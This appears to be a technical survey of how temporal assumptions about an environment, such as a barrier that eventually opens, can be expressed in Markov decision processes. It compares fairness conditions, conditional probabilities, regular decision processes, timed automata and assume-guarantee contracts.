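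An automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula it is built from, though Brafman and De Giacomo report that this blow-up often does not occur in practice. They also prove that any algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For rewards that depend on the past, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes a construction that yields the smallest equivalent MDP, which may still be huge, as the delayed signal shows.

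Rules can describe delays more briefly than an MDP without being able to express more. In *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025) use if-then rules whose effects arrive after different delays, and write that earlier work showed such rules can express what MDPs cannot. In their example, a patrol car reaches the next location after one time unit and an officer on foot after two. An MDP whose states contain only the two locations cannot describe this, but one with an extra "halfway" value for the officer can. More generally, if a model has $m$ true-or-false facts and no delay exceeds $d$ steps, a record of the last $d$ steps takes at most $2^{md}$ values, which is finite but may be far too many to store.

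Mukherji and colleagues also trained a learning agent in a simulator built on their rules, and it won 26% more often with the delays than under the Markov assumption. This is good evidence that leaving out the history does harm, but it doesn't show whether a larger MDP could include that history.

*Spatio-Temporal Reasoning About Agent Behavior* (Shakarian, 2011) uses rules of the form "G becomes true with a probability between L and U within T time units after F becomes true". The manufacturer's guarantee is a single rule of this form, with both bounds set to 1. The rule leaves the rest of the barrier's behaviour open, including the probability of each delay, which no enlargement of an MDP's state can do. The five-state model had to either invent those probabilities or turn the delay into a choice. However, drawing conclusions from a set of such rules is coNP-hard, so no algorithm is likely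 to be fast on every set.

Compact storage helps with models that are large but regular. Storm, another model checker, has an engine based on binary decision diagrams, which Andriushchenko and colleagues single out as a particular strength, and PRISM includes a library for them. Such a diagram represents a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions about single bits, and stores identical parts only once. Three bits can encode the five states of one barrier, and three questions are enough to identify the valid codes. Thirty questions therefore describe all 9,765,625 states of ten barriers.

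The delayed signal also compresses well. For a delay of twenty steps, the model has over a million states, but a decision diagram with about sixty nodes, each testing one bit, can describe how each bit copies its neighbour's old value. The diagram is this small only if it tests each new bit right next to the old bit that it copies. If it tests all the old bits first, it needs about as many nodes as there are states.

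Even when the model is compact, the model checker may need a lot of memory, because it also has to store a probability for every state while it computes. If these probabilities follow no simple pattern, the diagram that holds them can grow as large as a plain list.

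## Can an MDP say that something will eventually happen without saying how likely it is?

A modeller can build a deadline or an order of events into an MDP by adding counters and remembered bits to its states. Suppose instead that the manufacturer gives no deadline, and we know only that a requested barrier eventually opens, whether after two steps or two thousand. In LTL this assumption is $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{open})$, a liveness property. A counter cannot express it, because the delay has no upper limit.

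### Two models of the barrier

Suppose the robot's program always requests, waits until the barrier opens and then crosses, so that only the barrier's behaviour is left to model.

The modeller can make the barrier's opening a choice. The state *waiting* then has two actions: *raise*, which leads to *open*, and *hold*, which leads back to *waiting*. One policy always picks *hold*, so the minimum probability that the barrier ever opens is 0. The minimum probability that the robot reaches a door behind the barrier is therefore also 0, however good the robot's program is.

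Alternatively, the barrier can open at each step with a fixed probability $p$. It then eventually opens with probability 1 for every $p$ above 0, so assuming that it eventually opens gives no reason to prefer one such $p$ over another. But the choice of $p$ determines the full distribution of waiting times. The delay is exactly $k$ steps with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, and its mean is $1/p$. With $p = 0.5$ the robot waits two steps on average, and with $p = 0.01$ it waits a hundred. If its battery lasts for ten steps of waiting, it gets through with probability 0.999 in the first case and 0.096 in the second.

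Even if the verifier only checks what happens with probability 1, the results can be stronger than the assumption supports, although they are the same for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot makes requests forever, and the requirement is that the barrier opens at the first step for at least one of them. The random model meets this requirement with probability 1. A real barrier that always takes exactly three steps satisfies the assumption but never meets the requirement.

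### Why transitions alone cannot express "eventually"

The possible transitions of an MDP, without their probabilities, form a graph. The infinite paths from the graph's initial state form a closed set, which means that the set contains every infinite sequence whose finite beginnings can each be continued to some member of the set. Every step of such a sequence lies in one of its finite beginnings and is therefore a transition of the graph, so the whole sequence is a path.

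The assumption that a requested barrier eventually opens is a liveness property, so any finite period of waiting can be extended to a run that satisfies it. This holds for every finite prefix of the run on which the robot waits forever, but the barrier never opens on that run. The runs that satisfy the assumption therefore do not form a closed set.

Adding more states labelled "waiting" does not solve the problem if the graph is finite. If a graph with $N$ states allows a delay of more than $N$ steps, some waiting state must repeat during the delay, and the robot can go round that loop forever. A finite graph therefore either limits every delay to $N$ steps or allows endless waiting, so it cannot express the assumption, which sets no deadline but rules out endless waiting.

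An infinite graph can express that the barrier will eventually open without assigning probabilities to the delays. Each request leads to one of infinitely many countdown states, one for every finite delay, and the barrier opens when the countdown ends, so no path waits forever. However, a model checker that lists states one by one cannot explore all of this graph.

The closed sets are exactly the safety properties, because every sequence outside a closed set has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that cannot be continued to a member of the set. The transitions of a finite model can therefore express a deadline, since they can forbid a particular move at a particular moment. They cannot express "eventually", because waiting one more step is never in itself a violation.

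The endless path stays in the graph when probabilities are added, but it has probability 0. In *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009) call the statement that almost all paths reach a set of states slightly weaker than the statement that all paths do. The weaker statement would be enough for most purposes, but a finite MDP cannot guarantee even this without also fixing a minimum rate of opening.

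Suppose that in an MDP with $N$ states, the barrier opens with probability 1 after a request, whatever the policy. Then there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, at any point during the wait, the barrier opens within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$ under every policy. To prove this, let $S_k$ be the set of states from which some policy can be certain to avoid *open* for $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, $S_k$ can only lose states, and once $S_{k+1} = S_k$, the set never changes again, so it stops changing by $k = N$. If $S_N$ contained a state that the robot can be in while waiting, some policy could keep the barrier down forever from there, which contradicts the guarantee. So the barrier has a positive probability of opening within $N$ steps under every policy. One of the finitely many deterministic policies that count steps attains the minimum probability over those $N$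 steps, so the minimum is positive.

The probability of waiting more than $jN$ steps is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$, and the mean delay is at most $N/\varepsilon$. An MDP can leave the distribution of delays partly unspecified, but it cannot guarantee that the barrier will open without constraining the rate. Giving a range for $p$ instead of a single value doesn't change this, because a range with a positive lower end fixes a slowest rate, and a range that starts at 0 allows the barrier to stay down forever.

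### Fairness conditions

The usual remedy keeps the choice between *raise* and *hold* but excludes some policies. Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998) observe in *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness* that some liveness properties of systems with choice can be established only by assuming fairness. Their logic can express properties such as "every request is eventually granted with probability at least $p$". They interpret it in three ways, one that covers all policies and two that cover only fair ones.

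Under a common definition, a path is fair if, in every state it visits infinitely often, it takes every available action infinitely often. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, calls a policy fair if, from every state, its paths are fair with probability 1. The policy that always picks *hold* is unfair because it stays in *waiting* forever and never picks *raise*. Under every fair policy, the barrier opens with probability 1.

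Katoen also shows how a checker computes the minimum probability of reaching a target under fair policies. The checker first finds the states from which some fair policy avoids the target with probability 1. From these states, and only these, a policy can avoid the target and make sure of reaching an end component that contains no target state and where it can stay forever and still be fair. The minimum is then 1 minus the maximum probability of reaching such a state before the target. In the barrier model, *waiting* with the action *hold* is an end component without *open*, but a policy that stays there is unfair. No state qualifies, so the minimum is $1 - 0 = 1$. Users of the PRISM model checker can turn on fairness for MDPs with the switch `-fair`, listed in PRISM's *Other options*.

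Fairness has no effect on deadlines. Jansen, in *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*, reproduces a page on which Baier and Kwiatkowska give the reason: whatever a policy does in the first $k$ steps, it can act fairly afterwards. A fair policy can hold the barrier down for a million steps and then raise it. The minimum probabilities from *waiting* are:

| Model of the barrier | Opens eventually | Opens within 3 steps | Opens within 100 steps |
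|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, all policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice, fair policies only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, $p = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.875 | almost 1 |
| Random, $p = 0.01$ | 1 | 0.030 | 0.634 |

The second row fits the assumption, because the barrier is certain to open but the model does not specify when. Fair policies can produce delays that no finite Markov chain can. For example, a policy might raise the barrier at the $k$th step of waiting with probability $1/(k+1)$. The probability that the robot is still waiting after $k$ steps is then also $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks to 0 so slowly that the mean delay is infinite.

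A fairness condition therefore can't guarantee that a robot acts before its battery runs out, because however long the battery lasts, some fair policy waits longer. It also doesn't affect safety questions. Katoen notes that the maximum probability of reaching a state, such as a collision, is the same with and without fairness, provided the condition is realisable, meaning that some fair policy exists. If none exists, every claim about all fair policies is vacuously true.

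The version that covers every action also excludes too much. If the robot returns to the barrier infinitely often, a policy that always raises the barrier immediately is unfair, because it never picks *hold*. The manufacturer would surely say that this barrier eventually opens. If the modeller has also left the robot's decisions unspecified, fairness forces the robot to make requests too, and verification will never reveal a controller that stays idle. It is safer to specify which choice has to be fair. The condition $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{open}$ requires that if the robot waits infinitely often, the barrier opens infinitely often. In this model the condition is equivalent to the assumption, because the robot leaves *waiting* only when the barrier opens.

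Random choice amounts to a much stronger kind of fairness, so the random barrier eventually opens at the first step, while a merely fair one may not. Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998), in *On the Verification of Qualitative Properties of Probabilistic Processes under Fairness*, show that α-fairness, which Amir Pnueli described in 1993, is the only notion of fairness that is complete for linear-time properties that hold with probability 1. Roughly, α-fairness requires every outcome to occur infinitely often in every kind of situation that recurs. The past helps define these situations, as in "the robot has only just asked".

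### Making the assumption part of the formula

A verifier can also change the formula instead of the model or its policies. If $\psi$ is the assumption and $\varphi$ the requirement, the checker computes the minimum probability of $\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. Both are LTL formulas, so the implication is one too, and the same product construction handles it. On a run where the barrier stays down forever, $\psi$ is false and the implication is true, so the policy that always picks *hold* no longer lowers the minimum probability.

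The implication is also true if the robot itself makes $\psi$ false. Suppose the barrier has a light sensor and stays down while anything blocks the sensor. If a bug makes the robot stop in front of the sensor, the robot waits forever. The assumption that a requested barrier eventually opens is then false, so the robot passes the check with probability 1 without delivering anything. The problem is worse in synthesis, because the program searches for the policy most likely to satisfy the implication, and it will return one that blocks the sensor whenever trying to deliver might fail.

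The modeller can fix this by wording the assumption so that only the barrier can violate it. For example, the modeller can assume that if the robot is waiting with the sensor clear infinitely often, the barrier opens infinitely often. A robot that blocks the sensor forever cannot violate this assumption, so it still has to meet the requirement, which it fails to do. Choosing the wording takes some care, because the modeller has to think of every way the robot can interfere with the barrier.

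Even when the robot cannot influence the assumption, a high probability for the implication may be poor evidence that the robot meets the requirement. The implication fails only on runs where the assumption holds and the requirement does not. If the assumption holds with probability 0.1, the implication has probability at least 0.9 for any robot, so even a robot that crashes every time the barrier opens would meet a threshold of 0.9.

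### Conditioning on the assumption

The natural way to ignore the runs on which the assumption fails is to compute a conditional probability,

$$\Pr(\varphi \mid \psi) = \frac{\Pr(\varphi \wedge \psi)}{\Pr(\psi)},$$

which is defined only if $\Pr(\psi)$ is positive. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*, suggest using it for assumptions about the environment. For the robot that always crashes, the numerator is 0 and the denominator 0.1, so the conditional probability is 0, while the implication has probability 0.9. In general,

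$$\Pr(\psi \rightarrow \varphi) = 1 - \Pr(\psi)\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(\varphi \mid \psi)\bigr).$$

The implication is therefore at least as probable as the requirement given the assumption. These two probabilities are equal if the assumption has probability 1, and if either of the two is 1, so is the other. A threshold below 1 for the implication means little unless the probability of the assumption is also given.

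That probability is 0 for the manufacturer's three-step guarantee on the random model with $p = 0.5$ when the robot makes requests forever. The implication then has probability 1 for every requirement, even an impossible one, and the conditional probability is undefined.

In a Markov chain, Baier and colleagues build the condition into the model. Suppose that at each step of waiting the barrier opens with probability 0.5, stays down with probability 0.4 and jams for good with probability 0.1. The probability $x$ that it ever opens satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.4x$, so $x = 5/6$. To condition on the opening, they multiply each transition's probability by the chance of an opening from the new state and divide it by the chance from the old one. The barrier then opens with probability $0.5 \cdot 1 / (5/6) = 0.6$, stays down with probability 0.4 and never jams. Once it has opened, the condition is met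 and the original probabilities apply again.

The new chain satisfies the condition with probability 1, but its waiting times come from the old chain. Conditioning can remove the jam, which the assumption excludes, but it still requires a distribution that nobody knows.

In an MDP, the policy affects both the numerator and the denominator of a conditional probability, so dividing one maximum or minimum probability by another gives the wrong answer. An earlier algorithm took exponential time, but Baier and colleagues found one that takes polynomial time if the requirement and the condition are both about reaching certain states. They extend it to LTL conditions using automata. Their main idea is to send a run back to the initial state once it has violated the condition, which doesn't change the proportion of successes among the runs that satisfy the condition. The maximum conditional probability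 is then an ordinary maximum reachability probability in the modified MDP, and the minimum follows by negating the requirement, as it does without a condition.

They tested the method on a model of a wireless network protocol. When the model had 5,007,668 states, computing the conditional probability took 164.9 seconds, while computing the unconditional probabilities of the requirement and the condition took 12.7 and 18.7 seconds. On a Markov chain with 18,701 states, the method that changes the model took 24.7 seconds in total, while computing the numerator and denominator separately took 58.7 seconds.

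The extra computation is modest, but when the model contains choices the result can be misleading, because a policy can choose which runs to discard based on their outcomes. Suppose the robot delivers its parcel with probability 0.99 and drops it with probability 0.01, and then needs the barrier to open again on its way back. A policy for the barrier can keep it down forever after a delivery and open it after a drop. The assumption then holds only on runs with a dropped parcel, so the minimum conditional probability of delivery is 0. Under a fairness condition that requires the barrier to open, the minimum is 0.99. The minimum probability of the implication is also 0.99. The robot can also raise the conditional probability by discarding its own failures. If it blocks the sensor whenever it has dropped a parcel, and the barrier otherwise opens, only successful runs remain and the conditional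 probability is 1.

Conditioning is safer if no policy can influence the condition, or if the condition almost always holds. As an example of the second case, *Computing Conditional Probabilities* (Märcker, Baier and colleagues, 2017) examines a protocol for access to shared data in which conflicts are very rare, and considers the expected reading time given that no conflict occurs. If all we know about a barrier is that it eventually opens, a fairness condition is the better choice.

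### Adversarial and stochastic environments

The two barrier models represent two general views of an environment. In an adversarial environment, choices stand for whatever may happen, and the verifier considers the worst case. In a stochastic environment, events occur at random with known probabilities. *Modeling Unpredictable or Random Environments* (Wing, 2001) draws the same distinction for spacecraft and planetary robots. The environment of a robot on Mars is unpredictable because nobody can list everything that might happen to it. Engineers can list a power surge during a thunderstorm as a possible event, and they also know that it is rare.

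Wing describes two traditional ways of handling the unpredictable part and finds neither satisfying. Engineers can attach preconditions to the system's transitions, in which case "all bets are off" when a precondition fails. Or they can add an unexpected event that may occur at any time and sends the system into a fault state, in which case the answer to almost every verification question is "no". The answer is the same uninteresting "no" for the barrier that can stay down forever. Wing wants to establish that the system behaves correctly under the normal conditions that are highly likely, so she turns to stochastic models such as MDPs. She reports that colleagues, including some who had invented the techniques, were very sceptical. She suspects one reason is that no one knows where the probabilities come from.

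An adversarial model needs no probabilities, and its guarantees are broad. If the robot never hits the barrier under any policy, this holds whether the barrier opens at random, is operated by a guard according to mood, or takes longer to open with every request. Adversarial models therefore suit safety requirements, but they are a poor fit for questions about ordinary performance, such as how often the robot is late or how large a battery it needs, because the worst case may never occur in practice. A stochastic model can answer these questions, but the answers depend on how accurate its probabilities are.

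A temporal assumption separates the runs that can happen from those that cannot, but assigns no probabilities to the runs it allows. The statement that the barrier eventually opens is compatible with every distribution over finite delays, and with delays that follow no distribution. An MDP, by contrast, assigns a probability to every event once the policy is fixed. Choosing $p = 0.5$ therefore replaces a large set of possible barriers with one, and a result about that barrier may not hold for the others.

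An MDP can also combine the two views. Suppose records show that the barrier's motor jams on one request in 10,000, but we know nothing about the guard who decides when to raise it. The MDP can model the jam as a probability and the guard's decision as a choice with a fairness condition. The minimum probability that the barrier eventually opens after a request is then 0.9999, which depends only on the motor's records, but the minimum probability that it opens within an hour is still 0.

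## Which models add temporal structure to an MDP, and what does each give up?

Counters, fairness conditions and conditional probabilities work on an ordinary MDP. Other approaches change the model, by letting transitions depend on the history or by giving states a duration in seconds, or keep the MDP as it is and attach the temporal assumption to it as a contract. Each of these other approaches makes some facts about the barrier easy to state but has drawbacks.

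### Regular decision processes

In the regular decision processes of Brafman and De Giacomo, rules about the past determine the transition probabilities, and a finite automaton can track everything in the history that matters. Suppose the robot sees only whether the barrier is up or down, and the barrier opens within three steps of a request. Four rules describe it:

| History so far | Action | Barrier after the step |
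|---|---|---|
| barrier down, last action neither request nor wait | stay or request | down |
| barrier down, history ends with a request and at most one wait | wait | up with probability 0.5, down with probability 0.5 |
| barrier down, history ends with a request and two waits | wait | up |
| barrier up | cross | down |

The third condition is $\langle \mathit{true}^*;\ \text{request};\ \text{wait};\ \text{wait} \wedge \text{down} \rangle\,\mathit{end}$ in their notation. It matches any history that ends with a request, a wait and another wait that leaves the barrier down.

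To turn the rules into an ordinary MDP, a program builds one deterministic automaton for each rule. The new MDP has the states $S \times Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_n$, where $S$ is the set of visible states and $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ are the state sets of the automata. Among the rules for the chosen action, the one whose automaton is in an accepting state supplies the distribution over the next visible state $s'$. Every automaton then reads the action and $s'$ and updates its state.

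For the barrier, one four-state automaton can serve all the rules. It is in state 0 if no request is pending, in state 1 right after a request, and in states 2 and 3 after one and two unsuccessful waits. Pairing these states with the barrier's two positions gives eight pairs, of which the robot can reach five: (down, 0), (down, 1), (down, 2), (down, 3) and (up, 0). These are the states *idle*, *waiting-1*, *waiting-2*, *waiting-3* and *open* of the model with a step counter. The modeller doesn't have to design the counter, but the compiled model still contains it.

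*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) defines the same kind of process without formulas, as a tuple $(Q, q_0, \delta, e)$. Here $e(q,a)$ is a distribution over what the agent observes after taking action $a$ in automaton state $q$, and $\delta(q,a,o)$ is the next automaton state after observation $o$. The agent does not see $q$ but can work it out, because $q$ is a deterministic function of the actions and observations so far. As *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) points out, the process is Markov in its automaton states but not in its observations. The barrier is down in four of its five states, so those four look the same to the robot.

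This requirement excludes some simple barriers. Suppose the motor jams with probability 0.1 at each request, the robot cannot see the jam, and a working barrier opens at each step with probability 0.5. After $k$ unsuccessful steps, the probability that the barrier opens at the next one is

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5^k}{0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5^k}.$$

The probability that the barrier opens next falls from 0.45 to 0.41, 0.35 and 0.26, and continues towards 0 without repeating a value. Each $k$ therefore needs its own automaton state, so no regular decision process over the robot's observations describes this barrier exactly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state, describes it with one extra state for the jam.

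Brafman and De Giacomo show that regular decision processes are equivalent to the POMDPs whose hidden variables are a regular function of the visible ones. For any other POMDP with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, some regular decision process yields a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. Their proof ignores everything after a distant horizon, because discounting makes later rewards negligible, so the result doesn't extend to requirements such as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{open}$, which depend on arbitrarily late steps. In return, the restriction makes planning decidable. Finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over an infinite horizon is undecidable, but compilation solves any fully specified regular decision process, though it can be slow in the worst case.

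The compiled model is a finite MDP, so it still cannot express "the barrier eventually opens" without a minimum rate. Hahn and colleagues add conditions on the future, called promises, but these bind the decision maker. In their example, a robot that passes through a dirty area promises to visit a decontamination station before it re-enters a clean lab. If it breaks the promise, it receives the worst possible payoff, whatever rewards it has collected. Attaching the promise "the barrier will open" to the robot's request would therefore penalise the robot if the barrier stayed down, but would not make the barrier open. Near-optimal policies are still computable for these processes, but the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard if the promises are LTL formulas, so some instances take doubly exponential time.

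### Rewards that depend on the history

Sometimes the past matters to the goal and not to the world. Suppose the robot earns a reward for delivering a parcel only if someone has ordered one since the last delivery. The barrier and the roads behave as before, and only the score depends on the history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with introducing such models in 1996. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines them as MDPs with one change, a reward function $R$ that takes the whole sequence of states so far. If $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward

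$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Bigl[\,R(s_0) + \gamma\, R(s_0 s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_0 s_1 s_2) + \dots\Bigr].$$

If the reward is a regular function of the history, an automaton can track it, and the product of the MDP and the automaton is again an ordinary MDP. This resembles compiling a regular decision process, except that here the automaton does not affect the MDP's transition probabilities, such as the probability that the barrier opens.

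An environment assumption therefore doesn't belong in the reward. Suppose a modeller subtracts a point whenever the three-state barrier takes more than three steps to open. One request in eight is still late in the model, so a robot trained on it learns that using the barrier can lose points. It may then take a long detour around a real barrier that always opens on time.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses how to generate such rewards. It starts from a Boolean reward monitor, an automaton that reads the run and outputs a number at each step. For "A, then B", the monitor outputs 0 until the robot has visited both places in order, and then 1. A robot learning from this monitor gets no feedback until it happens to complete the task, which makes long tasks hard to learn.

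Their quantitative monitor uses labels with values between 0 and 1, such as how close the robot is to the depot, and adds registers that store numbers. For "eventually close to the depot", a register keeps the highest closeness so far, so a robot that reaches 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.4 has a score of 0.5. For "always", the register keeps the lowest value. The number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula. After a robot violates a safety formula, the monitor outputs a fixed penalty, or zero, for the rest of the run. In their experiments, robots trained with quantitative monitors did at least as well as those trained with Boolean ones, and in some environments better. The registers' contents must be part of the state, because the reward depends on them.

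Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace the true-or-false labels with formulas about numbers and other data. A warehouse robot at position $(x,y)$ that should be within distance $r$ of a shelf at $(x_o,y_o)$, with object H123 weighing under 10 units, satisfies

$$(x-x_o)^2 + (y-y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; w < 10.$$

A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so nobody has to program a separate detector for each label, but decidability then depends on the kind of data. Quantifiers, and operators that compare a variable with its own next value, can cause further decidability problems. Olivieri and colleagues identify a part of the logic whose only decidability problems come from the underlying data theory.

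Even when a reward is well designed, checking the requirement is still necessary. In Hahn and colleagues' example of a robot in a laboratory, one door of the clean lab offers a shortcut, but a device there may disable the robot the first time it crosses. If the risk is small enough, the policy with the highest expected reward takes the shortcut, even though the robot is most likely to complete the task by going the long way round.

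### Delays in seconds

Time in an MDP is a number of steps. If a robot leaves a state with the same probability $p$ at every step, the number of steps it stays there has a geometric distribution, with mean $1/p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-p}/p$. The relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is $\sqrt{1-p}$. For a barrier motor that takes 2.25 seconds on average, modelled in steps of 10 milliseconds, $p$ is $1/225$ and the relative spread is 0.998. If the real motor takes between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, with all times in this range equally likely, its relative spread is 0.064, so the model overstates the spread by a factor of more than 15.

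A semi-Markov decision process adds a random delay to each transition of an MDP. When the robot chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the model draws a next state $s'$ from $\delta(s,a)$ and a delay from any distribution the modeller specifies for $s$, $a$ and $s'$. In the barrier example, the action *wait* leads from *waiting* to *open* after a time drawn uniformly from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. Questions without a time limit, such as whether the robot ever reaches the door, depend only on the next-state probabilities and are as easy to answer as in an MDP. Questions with a deadline require integrals over the delays, which programs usually approximate.

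Each change of state resets the model's elapsed time. Suppose the robot's low-battery light comes on 1.9 seconds after the request. The system moves from *waiting* to *waiting with low battery* and draws a new delay, so the modeled robot waits at least another 2.0 seconds, although the real motor needs at most 0.6.

Generalized semi-Markov processes fix this by giving each event its own timer. The timers for the motor and the battery both count down, the event whose timer runs out first determines the next state, and every other event that can still occur keeps its remaining time. *Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events* (Younes, 2005) adds actions to obtain the generalized semi-Markov decision process. The future now depends on the remaining time on every timer, and because these times are real numbers, a checker cannot list the states.

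To verify a system, Younes's program simulates runs and uses a statistical test to decide whether the probability of a property is above a given threshold. The answer may be wrong, but the user can make the chance of error as small as desired by simulating more runs. The simulation also needs a policy to make every choice, so the result applies only to that policy.

For planning, he approximates the process by a continuous-time MDP, in which every delay is exponential. A single exponential delay has a relative spread of 1, but a chain of them is more regular. Suppose the motor passes through $k$ phases in a row, each with an independent exponential duration of mean $m/k$. Each phase has variance $(m/k)^2$, so the total duration has mean $m$, variance $m^2/k$ and standard deviation $m/\sqrt{k}$. Its relative spread is therefore $1/\sqrt{k}$, the smallest that any arrangement of $k$ exponential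 phases can give.

| Relative spread | Phases needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 6.4% (the motor) | 243 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

Halving the spread takes four times as many phases, and a delay with no spread would take infinitely many. Ten motors running at once, with 243 phases each, have about $7 \times 10^{23}$ combinations of phases. Even with 243 phases, the chain matches only the motor's mean and spread. About 4.5% of the chain's openings take longer than 2.5 seconds, which the real motor never does. A discrete counter with steps of 10 milliseconds needs 250 values and never exceeds 2.5 seconds, so it is the better choice for a strict deadline. Phases are more useful for delays that vary a lot, which need only a few phases, and for systems whose events have no common step length.

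The phases also serve as a rough memory of how long the robot has waited. Younes shows that using this memory can lead to better policies than ignoring the history. But the phases exist only in the model, so a real robot has to estimate the current phase from the elapsed time.

### Probabilistic timed automata

The semi-Markov model of the barrier needed a distribution over opening times, but a manual may state only that the barrier opens after 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. A probabilistic timed automaton can express this range without a distribution. It has a finite set of locations and real-valued clocks that all advance at the same speed. A guard is a condition on the clocks that must hold for a transition to occur, and an invariant is a condition that must hold for the system to remain in a location. A transition can reset clocks to zero and choose the next location at random.

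The barrier needs one clock, $x$:

| Location | Invariant | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| idle | none | request: reset $x$ and go to waiting with probability 0.9999, to jammed with probability 0.0001 |
| waiting | $x \leq 2.5$ | open: possible once $x \geq 2.0$, goes to open |
| open | none | cross: goes to idle |
| jammed | none | none, time simply passes |

The guard prevents the barrier from opening before 2.0 seconds, and the invariant prevents it from opening after 2.5 seconds. The policy chooses the opening time within that range. The minimum and maximum probabilities that the barrier opens within 2.5 seconds of a request are both 0.9999. For 2.2 seconds, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 0.9999. The semi-Markov model with the same jam gives a single probability for 2.2 seconds, about 0.4, but only because its modeller assumed that all opening times are equally likely.

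Although the clock can take infinitely many values, a checker can advance time in whole units without changing the minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a location. This works if every guard and invariant compares a single clock with a constant, using only $\leq$ and $\geq$, and each constant is a whole number of units. The constants 2.0 and 2.5 allow units of half a second, so the clock needs only six values from 0 to 2.5. If the robot gives up after 2.2 seconds, the unit shrinks to a tenth of a second and the clock needs 26 values. A constant of 2.001 seconds would require units of a millisecond, and with several clocks, the numbers of values multiply.

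Andriushchenko and colleagues note that tools can turn probabilistic timed automata into equivalent MDPs, and they treat the two alike in their tool survey. PRISM supports these automata. So does mcsta, the Modest Toolset's model checker, which also handles stochastic timed automata, where delays can follow probability distributions.

Without the invariant, the barrier may stay in *waiting* forever, so an "eventually" property still needs a fairness condition. The checker must also exclude policies that keep total elapsed time below a finite bound. Otherwise, a policy could take infinitely many steps in the first two seconds, and the clock would never reach the guard.

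### Assume-guarantee contracts

A verifier can also keep the temporal fact outside the model, in a contract such as the assume-guarantee triple for the machine and its controller. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, require the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ to be safety properties, each with a finite automaton that recognises violations. The contract $\langle A \rangle_{\geq p_A}\, M\, \langle G \rangle_{\geq p_G}$ holds for a component $M$ if every policy $\sigma$ satisfies

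$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(A) \geq p_A \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(G) \geq p_G.$$

Suppose the robot makes one request. With probability 0.9 its battery lasts ten steps of waiting, and with probability 0.1 it is weak and lasts only two. The robot's model doesn't include a barrier motor, so the policy determines when the barrier opens. Let $A$ be "the barrier opens within three steps", with $p_A = 0.95$, and let $G$ be "the battery does not run out at the barrier".

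Checking the two properties separately is no help. Some policy violates $G$ with probability 1, by keeping the barrier down forever, but it violates $A$ as well. The question is whether a single policy can respect $A$ often enough and still violate $G$ too often. The checker therefore runs both automata alongside the robot's model. The contract holds exactly if no policy of this product achieves both

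$$\Pr(\text{no violation of } A) \geq p_A \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\text{violation of } G) > 1 - p_G.$$

This is a multi-objective query, a search for one policy that meets several probability bounds at once. The tutorial by Forejt and colleagues explains how to answer such queries with linear inequalities. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the variable $y_{(s,a)}$ is the expected number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$. One equation per state ensures the policy leaves the state as often as it enters it, and each probability bound adds an inequality. If the inequalities have a solution, the policy that chooses each action in proportion to its variable meets all the bounds, and if they have none, the contract holds.

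In the example, the worst policy opens the barrier at the third step whenever the battery is weak. This respects $A$ but still drains the battery, which happens with probability 0.1. The policy can also violate $A$ with probability 0.05, which it does by keeping the barrier down for more than ten steps when the battery is good. Since the battery is good with probability 0.9, the policy must randomise and do this in only $0.05/0.9 = 1/18$ of those cases. The battery therefore runs out with probability at most 0.15, and the highest $p_G$ for which the contract holds is 0.85. For other values of $p_A$ above 0.1, the best guarantee is $p_A - 0.1$.

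To use the contract, the verifier combines it with a separate result about the barrier. If $M_1$ is a model of the barrier, $M_2$ is the robot and $M_1 \,\|\, M_2$ is the two running together, the proof rule is

$$\frac{\langle \mathit{true} \rangle\, M_1\, \langle A \rangle_{\geq p_A} \qquad \langle A \rangle_{\geq p_A}\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle_{\geq p_G}}{\langle \mathit{true} \rangle\, M_1 \,\|\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle_{\geq p_G}}$$

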